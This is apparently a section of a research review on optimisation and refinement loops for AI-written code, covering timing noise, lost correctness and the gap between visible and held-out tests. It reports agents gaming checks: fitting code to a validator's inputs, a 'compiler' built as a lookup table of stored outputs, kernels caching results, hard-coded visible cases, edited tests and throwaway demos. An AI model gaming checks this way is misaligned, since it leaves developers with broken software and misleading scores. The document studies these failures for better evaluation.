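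A less demanding approach is to time each program at several input sizes. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 102 tasks based on speed improvements that developers had made to three Python libraries. Each task has a grid of inputs that vary in properties such as size and data type, with a median of six combinations. For one patch by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the speedup grew with input size, reaching about 100 times, so a single figure for that patch would mean little without the input size.

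Most of the models' other patches had no measurable effect. Three models, working as agents that could explore the code and revise their changes, wrote correct patches for 84% to 94% of tasks, but running time changed detectably in only 15% to 18%. The developers' patches changed it detectably in 93%. Small inputs can't explain this difference, because the same inputs were large enough to show the developers' gains. The models, which included GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest.

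### When it is reasonable to fit the timed inputs

A program that will only sort lists of 50 elements should use the quadratic method. Developers often tune code to its actual workload, and compilers can do so automatically from a recorded profile. A speedup that depends on the inputs is a fault only if the user expected it to hold on other inputs.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 optimisation tasks. Some first-round speedups were far larger than any the team could later verify. In one case, the agent studied how the validation program ran the code, worked out the structure of its inputs, and rewrote the code to suit them. The team's criterion was that a speedup should remain similar on different but equivalent test data. They discarded the results that failed it and reran those tasks with stricter instructions.

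To apply the criterion, someone still has to judge which data count as equivalent. Cui and colleagues therefore combined automatic checks with expert review, and note that a valid specialisation for one workload can be a shortcut for another. A task description that states the expected range of inputs would settle many of these cases in advance.

### The fastest of many noisy timings

The second cause is timing noise, which can produce a false speedup even when the timed inputs match those in use. Suppose a loop times 100 candidates identical to the original. Each takes 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. The lowest of the 100 timings will be about 92.5 milliseconds, so the loop reports a speedup of 1.08 for an unchanged program. The next table shows how this false speedup depends on the number of candidates and of runs, assuming independent, normally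 distributed noise.

| Identical candidates | Lowest time, one run each | False speedup | Lowest average of 20 runs | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.4 ms | 1.05 | 99.0 ms | 1.01 |
| 100 | 92.5 ms | 1.08 | 98.3 ms | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 90.3 ms | 1.11 | 97.8 ms | 1.02 |

Timing noise is usually lopsided because interruptions slow a program down and little speeds it up, so very low readings are rarer than this calculation implies. But a slow reading of the original program also creates a false speedup, which may partly explain the false speedups that Shypula and colleagues found between identical programs.

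The size of the error has a simple formula when candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived it for loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small set of questions. The same arithmetic applies to timings. Let e be the standard deviation of the noise, s the standard deviation of the candidates' true running times, and κ the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws and 2.51 for 100. The winner's measured advantage then exceeds its true advantage by an average of

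κ e² / √(s² + e²).

With 100 identical candidates, s is 0 and the formula gives 3 × 2.51, or 7.5 milliseconds. If s is also 3 milliseconds, the winner appears 10.6 milliseconds faster than the average candidate, and half of that difference is due to noise. If s is 10 milliseconds, the winner appears 26 milliseconds faster, and only about 2 milliseconds of that are due to noise. Noise therefore matters most late in a search, when the candidates have similar speeds.

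A lucky timing can also stop progress. If the loop stores 92.5 milliseconds as the time to beat, a new candidate that truly takes 95 milliseconds has only about a 20% chance of beating that time in a single run, even though it is 5% faster than the stored program. Hu and Tang call a similar effect in their loops "lock-in". Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause. Timing the current program again in every round would avoid the problem but would require one more measurement per round.

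### Defences against noise

One option is to count the processor instructions a program executes instead of timing it. In *COFFE*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that repeated timings of the same program had a standard deviation of 2.4% to 5.7% of the mean, while for instruction counts it was at most 0.005%. Counting takes little computation, and in their data the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.96. They can still give different results, because some instructions take longer than others, especially when the processor has to wait for data from memory. In the re-scoring by Yang and colleagues, one of the three models had a speedup of 1.32 in instructions on the ordinary tests but 0.93 in time, so its programs ran slower on average.

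A simulated processor models these delays and gives the same result every time for a deterministic program, but it is slow. Shypula and colleagues ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label their data without timing noise. They removed tests that would have taken over two minutes to simulate, which excluded some of the long-running inputs that are most useful for comparing algorithms.

Repeating runs works on ordinary hardware, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. In the example with 100 identical candidates, bringing the false gain below 1 millisecond takes 57 runs of each, or 5,700 runs instead of 100. A trimmed mean like PerfCodeGen's removes isolated slow runs, but the loop still picks the lowest result. Repetition cannot average out a condition that lasts the whole session. Sarıkayak and colleagues therefore restart the software environment between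 sets of runs, and within each set they repeat the measurement until the estimate is stable or they reach a limit.

A significance test sets a minimum standard of evidence for a gain. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the original and the patched code 20 times each and removes outliers. It then lowers all the original times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and applies a Mann–Whitney test at each step. The reported gain is the largest reduction at which the patched code is still significantly faster (p < 0.1). This is deliberately cautious, so a small real improvement may count as zero.

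He and colleagues test one final patch per task. The same kind of test would offer less protection against chance results inside a search. At the 10% level, about 10 of 100 candidates that are no faster than the original would appear significantly faster by chance, and the loop would then choose among those. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but rejects more real improvements. The test also can't show whether a speedup on small inputs holds on larger ones. SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, which take 0.28 seconds on average with the original code, and Sarıkayak and colleagues object that nobody designed those tests to measure performance.

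The easiest defence is to time the chosen program again after the search and report only the new result. Hajizadeh and Jana's EffiPair does this by selecting a program using its own measurements, then running it separately in the benchmark's official scoring software. In the example, the winner would take 100 milliseconds on average in the new run, and the false speedup would disappear. A single new timing is still uncertain by 3 milliseconds, and the original program must be timed again too. Hu and Tang found the same pattern when they scored the first and last versions of their instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

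Fresh timing corrects the reported speedup but not the choice of program, because the loop may already have discarded a faster candidate. Like the other defences against noise, it also doesn't address unrepresentative inputs if the new run uses the same ones. Stress inputs help with that problem and make real differences larger relative to the noise, but the lowest of many timings is still biased low. Timing the final program and the original afresh, on inputs of several sizes that the loop never used, would check for both this bias and unrepresentative inputs.

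## Correctness before and after a few rounds of refinement

Two experiments measured most directly how a few rounds of refinement for speed affect correctness on held-out tests. In 2024, Waghjale and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on their benchmark, ECCO. In 2026, Hajizadeh and Jana re-ran ECCO's methods and two other published systems alongside their own system, EffiPair, mostly on newer models.

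### Three kinds of feedback on ECCO

In ECCO's editing task, a model has to speed up a Python program that someone submitted to a programming contest. The test set contains 794 of these programs, written for 48 problems. Each problem has an average of 3.3 public tests and 20 private ones. The model first rewrites the program without feedback and then revises its rewrite in one of three ways:

- Execution results: software runs the rewrite on the public tests and reports whether it passed and how much time and memory it used. If it failed, the model sees the error log.
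- Self-critique: the model explains in words why its program is wrong or slow, then revises it. The program never runs during this process.
- Critique of results: the model reads the execution results, explains the faults in words and then revises.

The table gives pass@1 on the private tests, followed by the average speedup.

| Model | First rewrite | Execution results | Self-critique | Critique of results |
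|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6%, 1.64 | 60.8%, 2.19 | 47.8%, 2.72 | 58.8%, 2.39 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5%, 1.44 | 54.6%, 1.51 | 15.8%, 2.02 | 16.2%, 1.37 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 49.4%, 1.49 | 39.5%, 1.49 | 26.7%, 1.55 | 26.1%, 2.13 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 42.5%, 1.43 | 33.2%, 1.59 | 15.1%, 2.08 | 29.8%, 1.54 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 34.2%, 1.58 | 20.9%, 1.60 | 8.5%, 2.16 | 18.3%, 2.90 |
| DeepseekCoder-7B | 29.8%, 2.11 | 27.4%, 2.34 | 13.6%, 2.73 | 19.6%, 3.54 |

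Every kind of feedback lowered pass@1 for every model. Execution results lowered it by 2.4 to 13.3 percentage points, and self-critique by 16.2 to 41.7. Waghjale and colleagues suggest that feedback in words can convey an optimisation strategy well but is poor at conveying whether a program is correct. Their prompts may also have contributed. In the self-critique prompt they ask the model why the program "is incorrect or inefficient", and in the revision prompt they describe it as incorrect or sub-optimal, even when nothing is wrong with it. A model that has to explain an error in a correct program may invent one and then break the program while trying to fix it.

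Most of the models broke more programs in the first rewrite than in the revision that followed. Waghjale and colleagues removed submissions that failed their tests when they built the benchmark, so returning the slow program unchanged should score close to 100%. GPT-4o broke about a third of the programs in its first rewrite, and revising with execution results then lowered pass@1 by about six more points.

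The speedups are harder to interpret. With self-critique, the paper counts 16.1% of WizardCoder's programs as faster than the original, but only 8.5% passed the private tests. The speed figures therefore either include wrong programs or cover a different set of programs from pass@1. Even if they cover only correct programs, they can favour the method that breaks the most programs. If each wrong program counted as a speedup of 1, GPT-4o would average 1.43 after the first rewrite, 1.72 with execution results and 1.82 with self-critique, which left more than half of the programs broken.

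Waghjale and colleagues also ran one to four rounds with DeepseekCoder. Pass@1 kept falling under all three methods, most slowly with execution results, while speedup rose with both execution results and self-critique. This is the clearest evidence from ECCO that more rounds reduce correctness further, but it comes from one small, old model.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In a separate check, Waghjale and colleagues found no variation in pass@1 across three samples, but they measured 32.9% for DeepseekCoder's first rewrites there and 29.8% in the main results. That 3.1-point gap is larger than the 2.4 points this model lost with execution results. The 794 programs also cover only 48 problems, so a single difficult problem can affect about 17 programs on average.

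In the benchmark's second task, the model writes a program from a description and then refines it. GPT-4o solved 25 of the 48 problems before refinement, 25 after revising with execution results, 23 after a critique of those results, and 18 after self-critique.

A model can also keep programs correct by changing them very little. Waghjale and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama on sequences of programs, with each sequence made up of one contestant's submissions for one problem. The model kept 70.2% of the programs correct, more than GPT-4o did, but its average speedup was 1.01.

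### Starting from a program that is already overfitted

Waghjale and colleagues collected another 157 programs that pass every public test but fail a few private ones, and called this set ECCO-FIX. These programs are overfitted before any model edits them. The table shows the percentage that passed all tests after each treatment.

| Model | Plain request for a faster program | Execution results | Self-critique |
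|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 17.1 | 36.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepseekCoder | 12.7 | 15.2 | 5.7 |
| CodeGemma | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| WizardCoder | 20.3 | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| StarCoder2 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

Execution feedback can repair incorrect programs, as Waghjale and colleagues conclude, but it did better than the plain request for only two of the five models. The advantage was about 31 programs for CodeLlama and about four for DeepseekCoder.

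The weak result is unsurprising because the starting programs pass all the public tests, so the execution results cannot reveal the error. A model repairs such a program only if it finds the mistake in the code or happens to replace the faulty part while making the program faster. Even in the best case, 63% of the programs were still wrong at the end. A loop that picks up an overfitted program will therefore usually keep the error or introduce another.

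### Lost correctness and overfitting

If pass@1 falls, the loop has broken some working programs, but it hasn't necessarily fitted them to the visible tests. Suppose three loops start from the same drafts for 100 tasks, and every program that passes the held-out tests also passes the visible ones.

| | Pass visible tests | Pass held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 70 | 66 | 4 |
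| After loop A | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| After loop B | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| After loop C | 84 | 66 | 18 |

Pass@1 falls by the same amount in loops A and B. A correctness gate would have rejected the programs that loop A broke and kept the earlier versions, because the broken programs also fail the visible tests. It would have accepted all the programs that loop B broke, since they still pass those tests. Loop C has the same pass@1 as before but 14 more overfitted programs, because it turned drafts that failed the visible tests into programs that pass only those tests.

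Waghjale and colleagues report results on the private tests only, so we cannot tell loop A from loop B in their data. The experiment's design suggests that much of the loss in correctness was the kind seen in loop A. They describe no acceptance rule, so a revision becomes the answer even if it fails a public test. Also, self-critique, which reduced correctness the most for most models, never ran the program during revision. It may have produced programs that pass the public tests and fail the private ones, but not by responding to test results.

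Repeated rewriting can introduce errors into programs even when speed is not the goal. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), models revised their own programs over several turns, following the kinds of instructions that developers prefer to give. Correctness fell by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano and by 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Average correctness on HumanEval across all the models dropped from 74.6% to 43.8%. But in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), where a model repeatedly rewrote 154 pieces of code to make them more readable, correctness fell by less than 1% per round.

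*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an experiment that shows overfitting. Over several rounds, a language model wrote candidates for merging intervals that overlap or touch, and another model scored them. Every candidate in every round passed every visible test, but correctness on the held-out tests fell to 0.667, a gap of about 33 percentage points.

The winning program merged two intervals if the second started at most 1 after the first ended. It turned (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), although these intervals don't touch. The visible test for touching intervals used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which both the correct rule and the faulty one merge into (1, 3). The judge gave the program a perfect score and quoted the faulty condition as a reason. This search selected for the judge's approval, but a search for speed could have kept the same program, since no visible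 test distinguishes the two rules. On two other tasks in the same experiment, the model wrote correct code from the start, and no gap appeared.

A program may score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones because the held-out tests are harder, so the gap needs a comparison. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, provides one by scoring a fixed reference design on both sets. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the gap for AI agents was 0.107 points of reward larger than the gap for the best known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. For a program optimiser, the natural reference is the program before refinement, scored on the same two suites.

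### Four systems re-run on newer models

Hajizadeh and Jana ran EffiLearner, LLM4EFFI, EffiPair and ECCO's three methods with the same models and scoring software. EffiLearner shows the model line-by-line profiles, and EffiPair shows it a fast program next to a similar slower one. *LLM4EFFI* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a model plan several algorithms, write programs for them and check those programs on tests it wrote itself.

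The three benchmarks differ in how many of the scoring tests a loop could use:

| Benchmark | Available to the loop | Used for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPerf | 3.9 inputs per task on average for EffiPair and EffiLearner, at most 3 for ECCO | 285 inputs per task, including the visible ones |
| ENAMEL | 16 cases per task | 20 cases, including the 16 that EffiPair and ECCO used |
| Mercury | the supplied cases | the same cases |

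LLM4EFFI used none of these tests and generated 20 of its own for each task. EffiLearner's 16 test cases on ENAMEL came from different random seeds. For the other loops, only EvalPerf is a real held-out test.

*Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) introduced EvalPerf with 121 tasks. A later version, used in *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), has 118. Hajizadeh and Jana's percentages are consistent with the 118-task version, in which each task accounts for about 0.85 percentage points. The next table gives pass@1 on EvalPerf before and after refinement.

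| Method | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCO, execution results | 82.2 → 67.8 | 82.2 → 83.9 | 85.6 → 83.1 |
| ECCO, self-critique | 82.2 → 61.0 | 82.2 → 80.5 | 85.6 → 70.3 |
| ECCO, critique of results | 82.2 → 50.8 | 82.2 → 75.4 | 85.6 → 67.8 |
| EffiLearner | 89.0 → 86.4 | 88.1 → 85.6 | 86.4 → 87.3 |
| LLM4EFFI | 89.8 → 72.9 | 88.1 → 89.8 | 86.4 → 83.1 |
| EffiPair | 88.1 → 89.0 | 89.0 → 91.5 | 89.8 → 89.8 |

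LLM4EFFI has no first draft comparable to the others, so its "before" figure is for a single program generated from a plain request. EffiPair's "before" figure is for the fastest of three drafts that passed the gate.

ECCO's methods lost correctness in eight of nine cases, by as much as 37 tasks out of 118. EvalPerf's speed score, which compares a program with reference solutions of varying speed, fell in all nine. With GPT-4o mini and a critique of the results, for example, it fell from 79.5 to 73.5. The trade-off in the original ECCO experiment, where speedup usually rose as correctness fell, therefore does not hold everywhere.

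EffiLearner lost three tasks with two of the models and gained one with the third. EffiPair gained one task with one model and three with another, and stayed level with the remaining one. EffiPair's speed score rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points over the two rounds, so it improved speed without losing correctness, although the gains on this benchmark were small.

Changes of two or three tasks are too small to mean much. The figures for EffiPair are averages of three runs, but each of the others comes from a single run. Results also vary with who runs the system. Ye and colleagues, who had tested GPT-4o mini on EvalPerf a year earlier, reported 88.1% for LLM4EFFI, compared with 72.9% in the re-run, and 44.1% for ECCO's self-critique, compared with 61.0%. But both teams found large losses with self-critique and much smaller ones with EffiLearner.

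Many of the remaining failures were there before refinement. EvalPerf takes its correctness tests from EvalPlus, which added tests to MBPP and to HumanEval, creating HumanEval+. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses the original tests as the visible suite and the added ones as the hidden suite. About 10% of the programs passed the visible suite but failed the hidden one, even though no loop had tried to make them faster. Some of these failures may not be real mistakes, because the task descriptions often don't specify the behavior that the hidden tests require.

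### Losses that visible tests could have caught

Results on Mercury and ENAMEL provide little evidence about overfitting, but they help to explain ECCO's losses. When ECCO's critique of results lowered pass@1 on Mercury, the new failures could not be overfitting, because each was on a test available to the loop. GPT-4o mini lost eight of 256 tasks this way, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash four and GPT-5 mini one.

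The losses on ENAMEL were larger, at 22, 6 and 11 of 142 tasks, although the loop had access to 16 of the 20 test cases used for scoring. It probably submitted most of these incorrect programs even though they had failed a visible case, as loop A does in the example above. Others may have failed only on the four unseen cases. The loop probably also submitted programs that failed visible tests on EvalPerf, but Hajizadeh and Jana do not report how many final programs passed those tests.

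The loops that kept most of their correct programs have rules against replacing a working program with a broken one. EffiPair returns the fastest passing candidate from its pool, and EffiLearner checks revisions on the visible tests. Hajizadeh and Jana describe EffiLearner as accepting a revision only if it executes and lowers memory use over the run. EffiPair's pass@1 was unstable without its pool, as described earlier, which supports the explanation that these rules help preserve correctness.

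With a gate of this kind, a loop replaces a correct program only with one that passes the visible tests, so any correct program it breaks becomes an overfitted one. EffiPair's results on EvalPerf are therefore more informative about overfitting than ECCO's. Over two rounds with a gate of about four inputs, the number of programs that passed all 285 inputs did not fall for any of the three models. But this is a net count, so EffiPair's repairs of failing drafts could hide a few programs that refinement broke.

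### A gate did not always protect correctness

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested a gated loop that aimed for cleaner code rather than faster code. It used current models and problems from contests held after the models' training data ended. In each round, the model saw up to three warnings from software that checks for style and security problems. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer warnings. The table compares a single attempt with the result after up to three rounds.

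| Model | HumanEval+ | New contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 → 86.1 | 27.7 → 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2 → 84.1 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 → 84.9 | 21.9 → 22.7 |

Three of the four models lost five to ten points on HumanEval+ despite the gate. If the loop's first drafts were as good as the single attempts, the losses must come from overfitting as defined here: within three rounds, the loop produced programs that pass the public tests but fail the hidden ones.

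Kadam found no clear change on the new contest problems and considers the large losses specific to HumanEval+. The models may have seen its solutions in training, in which case any rewrite would move them away from a memorised correct answer. Or their initial scores may have been so close to 100% that almost any change would be a drop.

The contest results are weaker evidence against a general problem than they look, because the experiment could not reliably detect score changes smaller than about 6 points. On HumanEval+, Gemma 4 31B lost about one in ten of its correct programs. It solves only 28% of the contest problems, so the same proportional loss there would lower its score by about 3 points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the drop would be about 4.5 points. But contest scores rose slightly for three of the four models, so the results don't suggest a loss either.

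Losses in correctness on EvalPerf may overstate the harm a loop would do to unfamiliar code. EvalPerf draws on the same family of tests as EvalPlus, where Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B and found that 58 scored below a single attempt. On another set of problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, 44 scored above a single attempt.

### What the comparisons cannot separate

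An acceptance rule is the most plausible reason why EffiPair and EffiLearner kept more programs correct than ECCO's methods, but the systems also differ in other ways. EffiPair chooses from three drafts, while ECCO starts with one. EffiPair's prompt puts correctness before efficiency, while ECCO's describes the model's program as incorrect or sub-optimal. The systems also use different feedback and different numbers of visible tests.

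The change in correctness also depends on the model. With execution results, GPT-4o mini lost 17 tasks on EvalPerf, GPT-5 mini lost three and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash gained two. Newer models therefore seem to lose fewer correct solutions in an ungated loop when they are given test results. But with self-critique, GPT-5 mini lost 18 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash only two, so using a newer model is not enough to prevent losses.

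Adding an acceptance rule to ECCO's loop while keeping its prompts, drafts and tests the same would show how much of the loss in correctness the rule prevents. Reporting each final program's results on the visible and held-out tests would then show how much of the remaining loss is overfitting. Neither study did this, and neither compared the refined programs with an equal number of independent drafts on EvalPerf.

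## Long searches against a visible test suite

A search of a hundred steps gives a misleading program many more chances to be selected than two or three rounds of refinement do. The experiment that comes closest to testing this directly is from an earlier version of SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. They let models optimise code for 100 steps on a public measure, then scored the results on a private one.

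### One hundred steps on a public measure

In each of 43 tasks from KernelBench, the model had to speed up the kernel for one GPU operation, such as an activation function or an attention layer. The public measure was the speedup of the kernel running alone. For the private measure, Zhao and colleagues put the kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained.

The other ten tasks are contest problems from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), such as planning a delivery route. Nobody knows the best answer to these problems, so a program gets a score for each input instead of a pass or a fail. The public measure was the score on a limited set of inputs, and the private measure was the score on the full hidden set.

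Zhao and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the public measure improved and the private one did not. A kernel run counts if its public speedup is above 1.0 and it either has a private speedup of 1.0 or less or fails the private evaluation. They define the hacking gap as the public improvement minus the private one, each as a fraction of the starting performance. A kernel with a public speedup of 1.8 and a private speedup of 1.0 has a gap of 0.8.

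| Model | KernelBench, hacking rate | KernelBench, gap | ALE-Bench, hacking rate | ALE-Bench, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

Each model ran each task three times. The figures on the right are rough because there were only ten contest problems, and Gemini's hacking rate on them has a margin of 19 points either way. The paper's headline rates, 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for contest problems, seem to combine these runs with others in which the model reviewed its own search.

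Overfitting on the kernel tasks also increased as the search went on. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks had improved on the public measure but not on the private one, and after 100 steps 57.8% had. Zhao and colleagues conclude that early steps produce most of the genuine gains and that later steps increasingly exploit the public measure.

The hacking rate could have risen only because more runs find a public speedup as the search continues, and a run can't count as hacking without one. Suppose that two in three public speedups fail to carry over, whether the search finds them early or late. If 40% of tasks have a public speedup after 10 steps and 87% have one after 100, the hacking rate rises from 27% to 58%. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what share of public speedups carried over at each step.

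### What the hacking rate counts

A kernel can meet the definition of hacking in several ways:

- It gives wrong results outside the public test. Zhao and colleagues mention edits that disable gradients, which a network needs for training but not for a single forward calculation.
- It is correct, but faster only for the input shapes that the public test timed.
- It is correct and faster, but the operation takes up so little of the training time that the network barely speeds up. If an operation takes 2% of the time, doubling its speed makes training about 1% faster, which timing noise can hide.

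Only the first of these is an overfitted program as defined earlier, and the published rates do not separate the three. A developer who wants faster training has reason to care about all of them, though the last involves a public measure that tracked the goal poorly rather than a shortcut.

The threshold of exactly 1.0 also leaves no margin for noise. A kernel no faster than the original would count as hacking about half the time. The best of 100 noisy public timings would almost certainly look like a speedup, while the private timing would be as likely to fall below 1.0 as above it. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed 32 unmodified programs and measured "speedups" between 0.923 and 1.017, with a median of 0.999. Noise alone cannot explain the kernel results, though, because hacking rates were well above 50% and public improvements exceeded private ones by 0.7 or more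 on average.

The contest problems are a cleaner test of fitting to particular inputs, because the public and private measures use the same scoring on the same kind of input. Hacking rates on these problems were lower, at a third to a half of runs.

### Asking the model to review its search

In some runs, the system showed the model the search history, including earlier candidates, their scores and the changes between them, and asked whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the model answered yes, the system added a warning to later prompts. This review added no tests and left the public measure unchanged. The table gives the average hacking rate for the three models.

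| When the review took place | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with probability 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with probability 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with probability 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A probability of 15% helped with kernels while 10% and 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing every new best score makes more sense, because a shortcut would first show up there. Such reviews lowered the rate for kernels by 19 points but raised it for contest problems by 21.

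### Thirty larger programs

The main SpecBench study is about writing correct software, not making it faster. Agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check features in combination.

Zhao and colleagues ran three agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. They paired each with three search strategies:

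- AIDE keeps a tree of candidates and usually builds on the one with the best visible score.
- Linear revises a single program and submits the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises a single program, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three of the four also wrote the paper that introduced it. Their results do not consistently favour AIDE. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points with all three strategies. Visible scores were nearly perfect in almost every case, so they showed little of these differences. The model mattered more than the strategy, and models that did better on a general-knowledge test tended to have smaller gaps.

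Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step to see whether more search widened it. The average gap for the middle half of runs rose late in the search with AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, remained high throughout and often rose. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap under any of the strategies.

The gap between visible and held-out scores can grow even while the programs improve. Suppose an agent's program passes 40% of the visible tests and 30% of the held-out ones early in a search, and 100% and 60% at the end. The gap has grown from 10 points to 40, but the program passes twice as many held-out tests. The curves show only the gap, so we can't tell from them how often held-out scores fell.

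*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents, does report such a fall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that matched keywords in a task to instructions for the visible task categories. These rules raised their scores on the visible cases by 8.1 and 59.4 points, respectively, but lowered each model's score on held-out cases by about 15 points. In another part of the benchmark, eleven runs ended with at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. One of these runs had hard-coded its two visible cases.

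Zhao and colleagues also found larger gaps on larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). This finding concerns the size of the task, not the length of the search. A large program has more features that can interact, which alone may make its combined tests harder to pass.

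### The compiler that stored its answers

One of the 30 tasks is to write a C compiler. In a run with Codex and AIDE, the agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, ran them, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looks up the source code in that table and produces a program that prints the saved output. The next table compares this "compiler" with two genuine ones.

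| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table that the search selected | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's C Compiler, built separately | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The search already had a working compiler of 7,900 lines when it switched to the lookup table. The table scored 97% and the compiler 53%, so the acceptance rule favored the table, although only the compiler could compile anything new. A single attempt might also have produced a lookup table, but here the harm clearly came from the selection, because the search had the better program and discarded it.

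Stored answers also appear in searches for faster code. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which GPU kernels seemed more than 1,000 times faster. A kernel could compute its output once, return the saved copy on every later call, and still pass the correctness checks.

### Harder tests or fitted programs

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they more often found missing edge cases or features that worked separately but not together. In one SQL database, for instance, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. That program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate, although their definition counts any positive gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking.

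The third compiler in the table gives some idea of how large a gap can be without fitting to the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and its developers used GCC's test suite instead of SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. SpecBench's visible tests for this task cover individual language features, while 61 of the 299 held-out tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs.

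Agents using AIDE had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. The difference of about 40 points is a rough estimate of how much of their gap is not due to the harder tests. This estimate is probably too high, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the GCC suite that had guided the compiler's development, which would have raised the compiler's held-out score.

Another experiment added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. This should have shrunk the gap if agents had merely lacked a reason to make the features work together. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combinations in those other tasks are simply difficult.

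How far the result supports their explanation depends on which tests the visible pass rate counts. If it still counts only tests of single features, an unchanged gap fits their explanation. If it includes the new tests, then agents passed the visible combined tests and failed similar hidden ones, which would be good evidence of overfitting.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve the software around another model, shows a similar pattern. Most submissions scored lower on held-out tests than the best visible score from the search. The paper concludes only that the best visible score is an optimistic estimate, because its data cannot separate overfitting through selection from a mismatch between the two sets of tests. This more cautious conclusion would also fit much of SpecBench, but clearly not the lookup table.

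### Bug fixes with hidden and revealed tests

In the bug-repair study by Ahmed and colleagues, described earlier, revision raised Claude's overfitting rate by almost four percentage points. The whole rise comes from 22 newly passing patches, 14 of which were overfitted. With so few patches, the true overfitting rate for such patches could plausibly be from about 43% to 80%. The models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are also old.

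The model could edit the visible test as well as the code, and it edited the test in four of the 22 cases.

Besides the pass-or-fail version described earlier, Ahmed and colleagues ran a version that hid the test but kept hints such as the line where the error occurred. Of the patches that then passed, 13 of 18 from Claude (72%) and 12 of 17 from GPT-4o (71%) failed held-out tests, more than when the models could see the test. The differences are only a few patches for each model, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from hiding tests, but it shows no sign of a large one.

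In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents told to write a software library left it incomplete when the tests were not part of the loop. When the tests were included, the agents passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

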